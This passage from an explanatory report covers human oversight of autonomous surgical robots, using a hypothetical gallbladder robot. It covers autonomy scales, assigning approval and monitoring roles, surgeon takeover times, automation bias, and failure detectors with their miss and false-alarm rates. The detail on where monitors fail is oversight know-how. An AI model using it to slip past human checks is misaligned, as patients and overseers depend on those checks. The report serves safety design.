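Lee and colleagues also counted a narrower class of machine. They left out radiotherapy robots, which need no incision, and looked for devices that move an instrument mechanically, which helps to explain why eye lasers are missing from their count. It does not explain why the two groups disagreed about bone mills, which both graded.

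Gumbs and colleagues identify the point at which the robot itself can injure the patient, while Lee and colleagues track how much of the planning it has taken over. A hospital needs to know both, but one number cannot record them. The number's meaning also tends to change as people repeat it. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes level 3 on Lee and colleagues' scale as performing entire tasks alone under oversight, but omits the choice between plans that is central to their definition.

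A level also describes a whole machine. Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its most advanced capability, whereas Ficuciello and colleagues put the bowel-stitching robot STAR at level 2 for sewing and level 3 for planning the stitches. If the hypothetical gallbladder robot had one level, the same oversight rule would cover both moving an open clip applier towards the duct and cutting the duct. The surgeon would then have to approve harmless movements repeatedly, or the robot could cut the duct without approval.

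A common scale would still be useful. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) calls for universal levels so that the law can allocate responsibility with more certainty, and regulators could use them to sort devices into broad groups. But as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the risk depends on the procedure, so the supervision should depend on it too.

### Four functions instead of one number

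The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical devices, offers a finer method. Its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, part of *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), divides what a machine does into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The person, the machine or both together may perform each function. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, describe the six-level scale as a simplification of these four functions.

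Applying the method to a bone mill removes most of the dispute. The planning software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it by accepting or changing it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the milling. Gumbs and colleagues describe bone milling in much the same way as Lee and colleagues, and the two groups disagree only about which autonomy level to assign it.

IEC's examples include a bone-shaping robot, a defibrillator and the exchange of instruments on a surgical robot. The exchange of instruments is a minor step that a single autonomy level for the whole robot would hide. IEC offers three ways to turn the answers into a grade (descriptive, binary and weighted), but a hospital can write an oversight requirement from the answers alone. IEC also warns that autonomy can add risk. Airlines often introduced automation to make flying safer, but in some cases it became a major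 cause of a fatal accident.

The technical report gives guidance on the operator's awareness of the situation, reaction time and ability to detect malfunctions, so Lee and colleagues seem too harsh in criticising it for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how people and robots work together. A more serious limitation is that the IEC does not intend the report as a basis for test procedures, so hospitals and manufacturers have to set their own pass marks.

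Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, show how to assign the functions for a robot that runs on learned software. Their proposed assistant would generate movements, monitor the tissue and instruments, and execute small manoeuvres within fixed safety limits, while the surgeon could override it at any time. The surgeon would select the task, and the robot would select minor movements within bounds that people have approved beforehand. The assistant is a design rather than a tested product, but this way of sharing the selection is worth copying because no surgeon could select every movement.

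The "selects" column is hard to fill in accurately when a robot uses a learned policy. In SRT-H, the upper program's instruction goes straight to the lower program, so the software does the generating and selecting together, and the surgeon never sees any options. A manufacturer that enters "surgeon" in this column has to make the robot stop, display its next action and wait for the surgeon. Without that pause, the surgeon can only interrupt the robot, which counts as monitoring rather than selecting.

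### Listing the steps and setting the limits

Writing oversight requirements begins with a list of the robot's steps. A step is the right size if one person can approve or refuse it as a whole and if it ends with the robot in a position where it can safely wait. "Divide the duct" is too large because it combines three clips and a cut. "Close the left gripper by two millimetres" is too small for anyone to judge. SRT-H's 17 steps are about the right size.

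Next, for each step, the hospital or manufacturer fills in the four columns with named roles, such as the surgeon, the nurse or the robot, and never "the team". The monitoring column should also record what each person can see. The surgeon sees the duct on the screen, the bedside assistant sees the robot's arms outside the body, and the anaesthetist sees the blood pressure. If the robot mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and is the only one monitoring that step, using the same cameras and program it used to choose the action, its check will probably repeat the mistake.

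The operating limits come third. In *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how control is divided in robotic surgery, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) recommend that every automated function come with a declaration of where it may operate, the conditions it needs, its uncertainty, how it can fail, how it hands over, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it. Nobody has yet validated their framework, but the list is a sensible template. They also argue that an arrangement of controls can work well during calm stitching but become dangerous once blood hides the view. The limits should therefore apply to each step, not only to the choice of patient.

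Nagy and Haidegger provide two scales for comparing the limits with the evidence. They grade the surroundings from 1 (a training model) to 5 (a living, moving body), and tasks from 1 (a simple exercise such as moving pegs) to 5 (work such as stopping acute bleeding, which requires anatomical knowledge and anticipating what will happen next). SRT-H operated on organs outside the body, which is grade 4 for surroundings, while a patient is grade 5. A manufacturer with only that evidence could not honestly include patients in its operating limits.

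The grades do not identify suitable patients, so the limits need clinical detail too. For the gallbladder robot they might require:

- a planned operation on a gallbladder without severe inflammation
- a critical view of safety
- a duct narrow enough for the clip to close completely
- a clear camera view and no active bleeding

Someone in the operating room must be able to check each condition, so a condition should be worded as "the surgeon and the assistant have both confirmed the critical view" rather than "suitable anatomy." If a condition stops being true partway through the task, the surgeon does the remaining steps by hand.

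### When human control is meaningful

The last task is to choose what the human does at each step, and for that a hospital needs a standard of adequate control. The usual standard is meaningful human control, which means that the person understands what the machine is doing, can change it in time and can fairly be held responsible. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, is part of the process but doesn't really control it. A surgeon who presses "confirm" whenever the robot pauses could also lack real control.

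Ficuciello and colleagues turned the idea into a graded policy for surgery. A teleoperated robot is at level 0 and meets the standard by design, because the surgeon makes every decision and can see whether the instruments follow. A level 1 robot may resist the surgeon's hand, for example when an instrument nears a forbidden region. The surgeon must be able to override that resistance and have enough time and information to judge whether to do so. At level 2 the surgeon picks a task, watches the robot perform it and overrides it promptly if necessary. At level 3 the robot proposes a strategy, and the surgeon must understand the reasons for it, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time. This may require software that can explain the proposal.

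The oversight policy also varies within each level. Because soft tissue is less predictable than bone, the surgeon supervising STAR has to check more often, and think harder about each check, than the surgeon supervising ROBODOC. The surgeon also needs to check the forbidden regions more closely if software learned them than if a person drew them. The gallbladder robot needs closer oversight for both reasons, since it works on soft tissue under a learned policy.

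By adjusting the surgeon's duties for the tissue and the software, Ficuciello and colleagues effectively concede that the level alone cannot settle them. Their policy fits the four columns well: the tissue affects how hard a step is to monitor, and learned software affects how hard a proposal is to judge before selecting it. The policy is an ethical argument, however, and rests on no measurements of surgeons at work. It doesn't specify how often to look or how long a sound judgement takes. (They also ask whether a robot should sometimes act without human control in an emergency, a question that belongs with automatic stops.)

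### Approve, watch or respond

Requiring a surgeon's approval suits actions that nobody can undo. Because the robot waits, a slow decision delays the operation by a few seconds rather than injuring a bile duct, and the log records who approved each action. But SRT-H's upper program issues an instruction every three seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one, and even 17 approvals per operation could lead a surgeon to approve out of habit, without looking. Tissue can also shift while the robot waits, so that the blades are no longer at the spot where the surgeon approved the cut. An approval should therefore lapse if the image changes.

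Having the surgeon watch the robot, with the power to stop it, keeps the operation moving and gives the surgeon a continuous picture of it, which helps in a takeover. This is a reasonable choice when an error develops slowly or the surgeon can repair the result. But the surgeon has to notice a rare mistake and stop it before it does harm, and automation bias makes that harder. In one variant, the robot announces its next action and goes ahead unless the surgeon objects. Ficuciello and colleagues raise this kind of veto for cases in which the robot's speed would benefit the patient. The veto is a poor way to authorise a cut, because a distracted surgeon's silence would count as approval.

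A surgeon who responds only when called could cover several robots, which would help hospitals short of surgeons. Nagy and Haidegger expect robots at level 3 and above either to deal with unexpected events themselves or to request a handover. This arrangement depends on the robot recognising that something is wrong. SRT-H's upper program misjudged whether a correction was necessary about one time in 20, and a robot that had misidentified the common bile duct as the cystic duct with high confidence would not call the surgeon. A surgeon who was called would not have followed the operation and would need time to understand it.

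The level of oversight a task needs depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and how quickly it could cause harm. Irreversible actions need approval. Actions that could injure the patient but leave time to intervene need someone watching. Having a person on call is enough only when the robot can wait without causing harm until that person arrives.

### The gallbladder robot, step by step

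The table applies these choices to the tasks the gallbladder robot performs after the surgeon has exposed the duct and artery. The robot repeats the clipping and cutting steps on each tube.

| Step | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the duct and artery | Surgeon and robot, separately | Surgeon | No movement | Assistant, on a second screen | Approve |
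| Load a clip or change a tool | Robot | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Respond when called |
| Move to the tube and hold it | Robot | Robot, within the approved area | Robot | Surgeon on screen, assistant outside the body | Watch |
| Place the open clip around the tube | Robot | Robot | Robot | Surgeon | Watch |
| Close the first clip | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon and assistant | Approve |
| Place and close the other two clips | Robot | Robot, next to the first clip | Robot | Surgeon | Watch |
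| Cut between the clips | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon and assistant | Approve |
| Withdraw and hand back control | Robot | Robot | Robot | Surgeon and assistant | Watch |

This gives five approvals per operation: one for identifying the tubes, two for the first clips and two for the cuts. The surgeon should name the tubes before the robot's labels appear on the screen, since seeing the labels first could sway the surgeon's judgement. The first clip on each tube should require approval, even though the surgeon can often remove it, because it determines which tube the robot will later cut.

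The surgeon should answer a different question at each approval, because different questions are harder to answer by reflex than the same prompt repeated five times. Before the first clip, the surgeon checks that the robot has the right tube. Before the cut, the surgeon checks that each side has the right number of clips and that the blades lie between them.

The row for the remaining clips is the weakest, because a clip that slips sideways could pinch a neighbouring duct and only a surgeon who is watching closely would stop it. A cautious hospital could require approval for these clips too until it has more evidence, which would add four prompts. The table is also easy to change. If a patient accepts the robot's clips but refuses its cuts, "surgeon" replaces "robot" in the "executes" column for the cut, and the other rows stay the same.

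### Who shares the oversight

Writing about medical robots in general, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues argued in 2017 that human oversight decreases as autonomy increases. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues disagree, arguing that the surgeon moves from performing to overseeing and increasingly shares the oversight with support staff, the hospital and the manufacturer. People still choose the robot's strategy, position the patient and enter the settings, and a mistake in any of these can make a working robot cut in the wrong place. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite research in which incorrect configuration and settings accounted for nearly 43% of reported equipment failures in surgery. The figure does not come from autonomous robots, but it is a good reason to include preparation in the list of steps.

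For the gallbladder robot, the manufacturer builds in the pauses, states the operating limits and trains the first supervisors. The hospital appoints the supervising surgeon, schedules enough staff and withdraws the robot if it performs badly. The nurse checks the size of each clip before loading it. The assistant helps the surgeon position the patient, confirms the tubes and keeps a hand free to reach the instruments. The anaesthetist keeps the patient from coughing or moving while the jaws are around the artery.

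If five people share oversight of the robot, each may assume that another has noticed a problem. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose standard "Robo-terms" that would assign responsibilities at each stage of an operation, much as standard trade terms settle who is responsible for goods in transit. These terms are still only a proposal, but a hospital can get much of the same effect by making one named person responsible for each check.

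Marano and colleagues hypothesize that automation may also move work from the surgeon to other staff instead of removing it. Until researchers have tested this, a hospital should not use the robot as a reason to do without the bedside assistant, as the Chilean surgeon Ricardo Funke did with an automatic camera. In the table above, the assistant is the second person who confirms the tubes.

### What the requirement must settle

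None of these frameworks sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor or lists the distractions a hospital should ban. A hospital will have to write its own rules on such points and revise them as evidence becomes available.

**The supervisor's qualifications.** Ficuciello and colleagues point out that robots could let less experienced surgeons offer difficult operations, but that perhaps only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong. For the gallbladder robot, the safer rule is that the supervisor must be able to clip and cut by hand and to convert to open surgery. The supervisor should also have practised recognising this robot's typical errors. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that existing courses mostly teach people how to use the machine. They recommend training surgeons to supervise a robot as they would a trainee, with simulators and with practice on real tissue. Marano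 and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 72 robotic bowel operations, in which junior surgeons reported a heavier mental workload than certified surgeons, although short-term results were comparable. Those juniors were operating under supervision, so the study offers little direct evidence about who can supervise a robot, but it suggests caution about leaving a junior surgeon in sole charge of one.

The supervisor should be in the operating room until someone has shown that remote supervision is safe. A surgeon in another city can press a stop button but cannot undock the robot or put pressure on a bleeding artery. Even the surgeon at the console has to scrub before touching the patient, so the requirement should also name a person at the bedside who is already scrubbed in. If a hospital allows remote supervision, a surgeon who can finish the operation by hand must still be on site, which removes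 much of the saving from supervising remotely.

One supervisor should watch only one robot during any step marked "watch" or "approve". If two robots each need a watcher for half of the operation, at unrelated times, both will need one at once for a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Staggering the operations would not reliably prevent this, because operations rarely run to schedule. Sharing a supervisor makes sense only if neither robot can begin a watched step until that person is free.

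**Distractions.** US aviation rules forbid airline crews from performing non-essential duties during take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. A similar rule for surgeons would ban phone calls, dictation and unrelated conversation while the robot is clipping or cutting. Teaching is harder to classify, because explaining the anatomy aloud may keep a surgeon attentive, while answering a student's question may not. The surgeon can pause the robot before answering. Equipment can enforce part of the rule. The da Vinci system already disables its instruments when the surgeon's head leaves the console's viewer, and a robot working alone could stop on the same signal.

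Nurses, assistants and anaesthetists need the authority to stop the robot without asking the surgeon. They may notice problems the surgeon misses, such as an arm pressing on the patient or a sudden fall in blood pressure. Marano and colleagues note that a surgeon absorbed in the console view can lose track of the room, and in their worked example the bedside assistant keeps a stop function. Some stops will be unnecessary, and stopping at the wrong moment has risks, so staff need to practise. But nurses who fear a reprimand for an unnecessary stop will hesitate when one is needed. The hospital should promise in writing not to punish stops made in good faith, and should let only the supervising surgeon restart the robot.

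**Manual skill.** A surgeon who supervises a robot for years may lose the ability to take over from it, and a trainee may never acquire it. The requirement should set a minimum number of gallbladder operations that each supervisor performs by hand every year, including difficult ones. If the robot takes all the easy cases, surgeons will operate by hand only on the inflamed and scarred gallbladders that lie outside its limits, without enough recent practice on ordinary anatomy. The right number is unknown, but a hospital could start with the number it already expects of surgeons who operate without the robot. It could suspend surgeons who fall below that number from supervising until they catch up.

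### Repairing a weak clause

Many policies would contain a sentence like this one:

> A qualified surgeon shall supervise the robot at all times and intervene where necessary.

Almost any conduct would satisfy this requirement, though it sounds strict. The surgeon could be qualified in surgery but know nothing about the robot, supervise from an office, or watch three robots at once. Because the requirement says only "where necessary", the surgeon would have to notice without help that the robot was targeting the wrong duct, and might notice only after the cut. After an injury, the hospital could blame the surgeon for failing to intervene, even if it had never given the surgeon a realistic chance to do so.

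A repaired clause for the clips and cuts might read:

> Before closing the first clip on a tube, and before each cut, the robot stops with its jaws open and shows on the screen where it will act. The supervising surgeon, who has passed the hospital's test for this robot, sits at the console and supervises no other robot. The surgeon names the tube aloud and, before a cut, counts the clips on each side. The bedside assistant says whether they agree. The robot proceeds only if the assistant agrees and the surgeon then presses the confirmation pedal. If the tissue shifts or the camera view fails before the robot acts, the robot withdraws and the team repeats the check. Anyone in the room may stop the robot at any time without giving a reason, but only the supervising surgeon may restart it.

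The clause specifies what the manufacturer must build and what each member of staff must do. It adds four pauses to the operation. If each takes 15 seconds, the patient spends one more minute under anaesthetic, which is a short delay in return for having two people watch every cut.

The hospital can also check whether people follow the requirement. An auditor can compare the robot's log with the video to see whether the robot paused, which tube it displayed and how long the surgeon took to confirm the cut. A surgeon who confirms every cut within half a second of the picture appearing is almost certainly not checking the picture. A longer pause doesn't prove that the surgeon identified the duct correctly, because a surgeon can look carefully at the wrong duct and still approve the cut. Only a simulator test with deliberate errors can show how often that happens.

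## Testing whether the supervising surgeon can step in soon enough

A hospital that asks a surgeon to watch the robot perform a step assumes the surgeon will have time to intervene. The hospital can test that assumption before the robot operates on anyone.

### The time condition

Supervision can prevent an injury only if:

> time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the robot to halt < time from the first visible error to the injury

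The first visible error is the earliest moment at which a competent surgeon watching the screen could tell that something is wrong. The time from then until the robot stops is divided into noticing, deciding, acting and halting. Noticing includes any video delay, and deciding includes judging whether the robot is about to correct itself. Acting means pressing the stop pedal, and halting lasts until the instrument is still. For a supervisor in another city, the network would delay both the video and the stop command.

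Suppose the hypothetical gallbladder robot's clip applier is 5 mm from an artery and drifting towards it at 10 mm per second. It will reach the artery in half a second (5 ÷ 10). If noticing, deciding, acting and halting take 1.5 seconds in total, the instrument will travel 15 mm before it stops, three times the distance available. The surgeon can step in soon enough only if the instrument moves more slowly than about 3.3 mm per second (5 ÷ 1.5), and otherwise the machine must stop itself.

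Slowing down adds little time. If the slow zone extends 30 mm around the duct and artery, crossing it takes nine seconds instead of three. The zone should cover the whole area because, if it covered only a margin around the artery, a robot that had misread the anatomy would slow down beside the wrong structure.

A speed limit doesn't help with every error. Once the jaws are around a tube, the robot can clip or cut it without moving any further, so it needs to pause for approval before the first clip and before the cut. A robot moving smoothly towards the common bile duct may give the surgeon five seconds or more to step in, but the movement looks normal. To notice the error, the surgeon has to recognise the anatomy, and may never do so.

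### How long people take to step in

The 1.5 seconds in this example is an assumption, and researchers have measured very little that could replace it. Nagy and Haidegger call time the most crucial factor in a handover, but in 2022 they found that studies of surgical automation rarely tested handovers. In February 2026, *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* still called the ways operators check a robot's work "comparatively underexplored". The best available measurements come from machines other than surgical robots.

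In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded runs, in which the robot eventually got stuck, and could step in once per tunnel by giving it a new destination. The 11 novices stepped in earliest. The 11 intermediate and five experienced users waited until closer to the point of failure. The researchers think these users knew the robot better and gave it more time to solve the problem itself.

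A delay that does no harm when a robot is stuck in a tunnel could injure a patient when a robot is working beside an artery. This is a concern with a robot like SRT-H, which can correct some of its own mistakes. A surgeon who has watched such a robot correct dozens of bad grasps has good reason to wait another second, and will probably also wait when it is making a mistake it cannot correct.

The tunnel experiment measured when people chose to step in, not how fast they could, so its times do not transfer to surgery. The pattern might transfer, but the evidence is weak because there were only five experienced users and the statistical analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as independent, which overstates its certainty. Still, a hospital should not assume that its most experienced robot users will be the quickest to stop the robot.

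Researchers have measured takeover times in driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is measured from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 takeover cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another set of 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. With a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the speed limit in the worked case would fall to about 1.8 mm per second.

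These driver response times could be too short or too long for surgery. They are measured from the car's warning, so they leave out the time a surgeon needs to notice an error that triggers no alarm. But some of the drivers were busy with another task, whereas the surgeon should already be watching the instruments, and pressing a pedal is simpler than steering around an obstacle.

Continuing the operation by hand takes longer than stopping the robot, because the surgeon has to work out where each instrument is and what it is holding. The total time researchers recommend giving drivers to take over from an automated car is a better guide to this longer delay than how quickly drivers first react. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds and, by Liang and colleagues' calculation, leave an average of six seconds after the driver has responded. More time is not always better, since drivers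 may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

The variation between people matters more than the average, because a speed limit based on the average response time would be too high for the slowest people to respond in time. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. If the slowest 5% of surgeons' responses took four seconds or more, the limit in the worked case would have to be 1.25 mm per second or lower. Liang and colleagues also note that times measured in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars, which is a reason to treat simulated results for surgeons with caution.

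A warning can also come too late for anyone to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars signalled the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, close to the half second in the worked case. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a takeover warning even if it came this late, so a hospital should ask how early it comes.

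### Staying alert when nothing goes wrong

People also react more slowly when they have had nothing to do. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 volunteers supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers had to spot changes that each lasted three seconds and judge whether they followed a rule. They responded more slowly the longer they had waited for a change. In about one trial in ten, they gave no answer. They also looked around the display less after long waits and as the session went on.

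These volunteers were not surgeons, and they never waited more than about a minute and a half for something to happen. A good surgical robot might complete dozens of operations without a dangerous error, which would make it harder to stay alert. But the gallbladder robot's part of the operation lasts minutes, not an hour and a half. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. A surgeon may therefore stay alert during one operation but be less attentive by the fifth of the day if nothing went wrong in the earlier ones.

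The volunteers' eye movements predicted their reaction times better than chance. A console could use an eye tracker to pause the robot when the surgeon seems to have stopped paying attention, but this prediction is too weak to rely on if it is only known to beat chance.

### Approving a wrong choice

An approval pause gives the surgeon time to decide, but the surgeon can still decide wrongly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced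 ones.

No hospital would use a robot that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the size of the drop does not apply to surgery. However, the experiment supports making the surgeon name the tube before the robot's label appears. Warning surgeons may not be enough. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. A manufacturer that relies on a paragraph in the manual may therefore fail to satisfy the AI Act's provision on automation bias.

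The effect can be much smaller. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, who abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 7% of cases. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a rate measured with one interface is a poor guide to the rate with another.

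Recent experiments with surgeons have had mixed results:

- In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, software that recognised anatomy helped surgeons choose where to cut in stomach operations. It reduced the odds of an unsafe line by about three quarters.
- In *Human-in-the-Loop Enhances Machine Learning Inference in Intraoperative Optical Coherence Tomography Glioma Imaging*, software mistook healthy brain tissue for tumour in 13 cases. Surgeons rejected the error in nine of them but accepted it in the other four.
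- In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real injuries with or without AI highlighting. In one video, 70.4% of surgeons with an advanced certificate recognised the injury with the highlighting and 84.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 84.6% figure means that about 15% of certified surgeons missed a real injury while looking for one, with no AI to mislead them. A hospital that relies on one expert to spot every error is therefore expecting more than experts can do, even without distractions.

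None of these experiments had surgeons supervise a moving robot. SAGES's white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation, but it does not measure that risk.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A surgeon and a robot together are not necessarily safer than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but slightly worse than the better of the two alone (a standardised effect of −0.23). The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Pairs tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

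For the gallbladder robot, this suggests that approval helps most while surgeons identify the cystic duct more reliably than the robot does. If robots become better at it, surgeons will sometimes overrule a correct choice. That is not a good reason to drop approval, because some wrong decisions in surgery are far worse than others, and studies of accuracy usually count them all equally.

Suppose the robot proposes the wrong tube in five of 1,000 cases. The surgeon catches three of the five but also refuses 2% of the correct proposals, or about 20. The robot alone would make five wrong decisions, while the robot and surgeon together make about 22 (two missed errors and 20 needless refusals). The pair is less accurate overall, but the number of wrongly clipped tubes falls from five to two. A needless refusal adds only a little time, provided the surgeon can place the clip safely by hand. A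 hospital should therefore count missed errors and needless refusals separately.

### How failure detectors work

Software can also monitor the robot, and raise an alarm or stop it when its behaviour differs too much from a normal run. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, built a simple failure detector for a practice task. They recorded the range of instrument positions and jaw angles at each step of correct runs, and the detector checked for movements outside that range. There was often enough time to correct such a movement before it led to a failure. But software that measures only the instruments cannot detect that tissue has slipped out of the jaws.

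Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use camera images as well. Their detector is built on a world model, software that has learned how the view normally changes after a given movement. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network compresses each camera image into a compact set of numbers.
2. The world model takes the numbers for four successive images, together with the next four movement commands, and estimates which views could normally follow. It learned this from successful demonstrations alone, so nobody had to collect examples of failure.
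3. The detector runs the image that actually follows backwards through the model. A normal image ends up close to the centre of a bell-shaped distribution and an abnormal one far from it. The squared distance from the centre is the failure score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and took the largest.

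The last step limits false alarms. If another successful run is like the first 19, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the highest scores of all 20. The chance that it ranks first and triggers an alarm is therefore at most one in 20, or 5%. This limit may not hold for a patient with unusual anatomy, because that run may not resemble the first 19.

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling tissue aside. Two tasks were simulated and two used a real da Vinci research robot with synthetic tissue.

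| Camera and type of failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Wrist camera, all failures | 95.6% |
| Wrist camera, failures the researchers caused | 98.7% |
| Wrist camera, failures that arose by themselves | 87.8% |
| Wrist camera, errors of position or alignment | 82.0% |
| Fixed camera, all failures | 46.2% |

With the wrist camera, the detector raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs. Across four training runs from different random starting points, it averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms. The 87.8% figure is probably the better guide to what a hospital would see, since real failures arise by themselves. The fixed camera missed more than half of the failures, so a hospital should also ask which camera a manufacturer used to get its figures.

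On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. It came after 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens, but after 3.44 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position. At 10 mm per second, the clip applier in the worked case would travel 9.8 mm before the average alarm, almost twice its distance from the artery, so the alarm would come too late even if it stopped the robot automatically. To stop before reaching the artery, the clip applier would have to move at less than about 5.1 mm per second with an automatic stop, or 2.0 mm per second if a surgeon needed another 1.5 seconds to respond.

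A detector of this kind also has a serious weakness. It looks for movements that go wrong, so it may miss a neat clip placed on the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct. Measuring the robot's confidence is not an adequate substitute, because a detector based on disagreement between three versions of the control program caught only 32.2% of failures in the same tests.

### Monitoring blurred and degraded images

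Smoke, blur and poor light can also make image-recognition software give wrong results with high confidence. Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, built a monitor for software that outlines surgical instruments in video. In about half a millisecond, it calculates the risk that an outline is wrong from 22 measurements of the frame, including the software's confidence, the outline's shape, how much the outline has changed since the previous frame, and the image's brightness and sharpness.

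The researchers trained the monitor on five kinds of image damage and tested it on a sixth. The monitor gave a wrong outline a higher risk score than a correct one about 81% of the time. A standard measure of the software's uncertainty did so only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. However, the test video came from three operations, and the monitor checks the outlines of instruments, not whether the software has identified the right duct.

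Setting the alarm threshold was difficult. One threshold wrongly flagged 40.4% of correct frames when the images were moderately damaged. Another missed 10% of wrong outlines overall, but 50.5% of those in the least damaged images. Using a separate threshold for each level of damage brought misses to about 10% at every level, but raised false alarms in the least damaged images from 12.8% to 58.7%.

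A manufacturer could reduce the false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. At 30 frames per second, waiting for ten frames adds a third of a second, which would use up most of the available time in the worked case.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose each of SRT-H's 17 steps fails 1% of the time, and a detector catches 95% of failures but also flags 5% of good steps. In 100 operations, the robot performs 1,700 steps:

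| | Number of steps | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step fails | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Step goes well | 1,683 | 84 | 1,599 |

The detector raises about one alarm per operation, and five in six of these alarms are false. It also misses about one failure in every 100 operations.

Alarms are even less reliable when the robot is safer. If only one step in 1,000 fails, the number of alarms barely changes, but about 98% are false. Reducing false alarms helps more. If the detector flags 1% of good steps instead of 5%, the original robot triggers an alarm in about one in three operations, and about half of the alarms are real.

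One false alarm per operation would be tolerable if it only paused the robot for a few seconds, but the greater danger is that surgeons learn to dismiss alarms. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists this alert fatigue among the main risks of AI in gallbladder surgery, and adds that an alert may be accurate but useless if it comes after a dangerous movement has begun. An alarm should therefore pause the robot before prompting the surgeon for a decision, provided that the robot can pause safely at that point. This gives the surgeon time to look, and even a surgeon who dismisses the alarm has to restart the robot deliberately.

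### A test a hospital could run

A hospital can measure most of this in a simulator before the first patient. The pass marks below are proposals, not official standards.

Twelve surgeons each supervise 45 simulated operations, in five sessions on different days. If the robot's part takes six minutes, a session of nine operations lasts about an hour. At least one session should come at the end of a working day. The surgeons use the real console and work with the bedside assistants who would be in the operating room. A hospital with fewer than 12 suitable surgeons could share the test with other hospitals buying the same robot.

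Before the sessions, each surgeon and the robot separately identify the duct in a set of recorded operations, to show how well each performs alone. The robot makes no errors in the first session, so that the surgeons have a chance to become complacent. Over the remaining 36 operations, each surgeon encounters 15 errors at unpredictable moments. The detector also raises about one false alarm per operation, or as many as the manufacturer's figures predict.

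Three people who are not taking part in the test independently mark the time of the first visible error in each recording, and the hospital uses the average of the three times. The simulator records when the surgeon presses the stop control, when the instrument stops moving, and whether it has touched anything it should not.

| Situation | Trials | Pass | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instrument drifts towards the artery or common bile duct, with no alarm | 60 | The robot halts before contact every time | Lower the speed or add an automatic stop |
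| The robot proposes the common bile duct as the cystic duct, with no alarm | 60 | The team refuses every time | Do not let the robot clip; redesign the approval |
| A real failure triggers an alarm, among many false ones | 60 | The team prevents injury every time | Reduce false alarms or make the alarm pause the robot |
| The robot proposes the correct duct | All other approvals | The team refuses fewer than one in 20 | Improve the picture or the training |
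| The surgeon continues by hand after a stop | Every stop | No injury during the handover | Change the handover and practise it |

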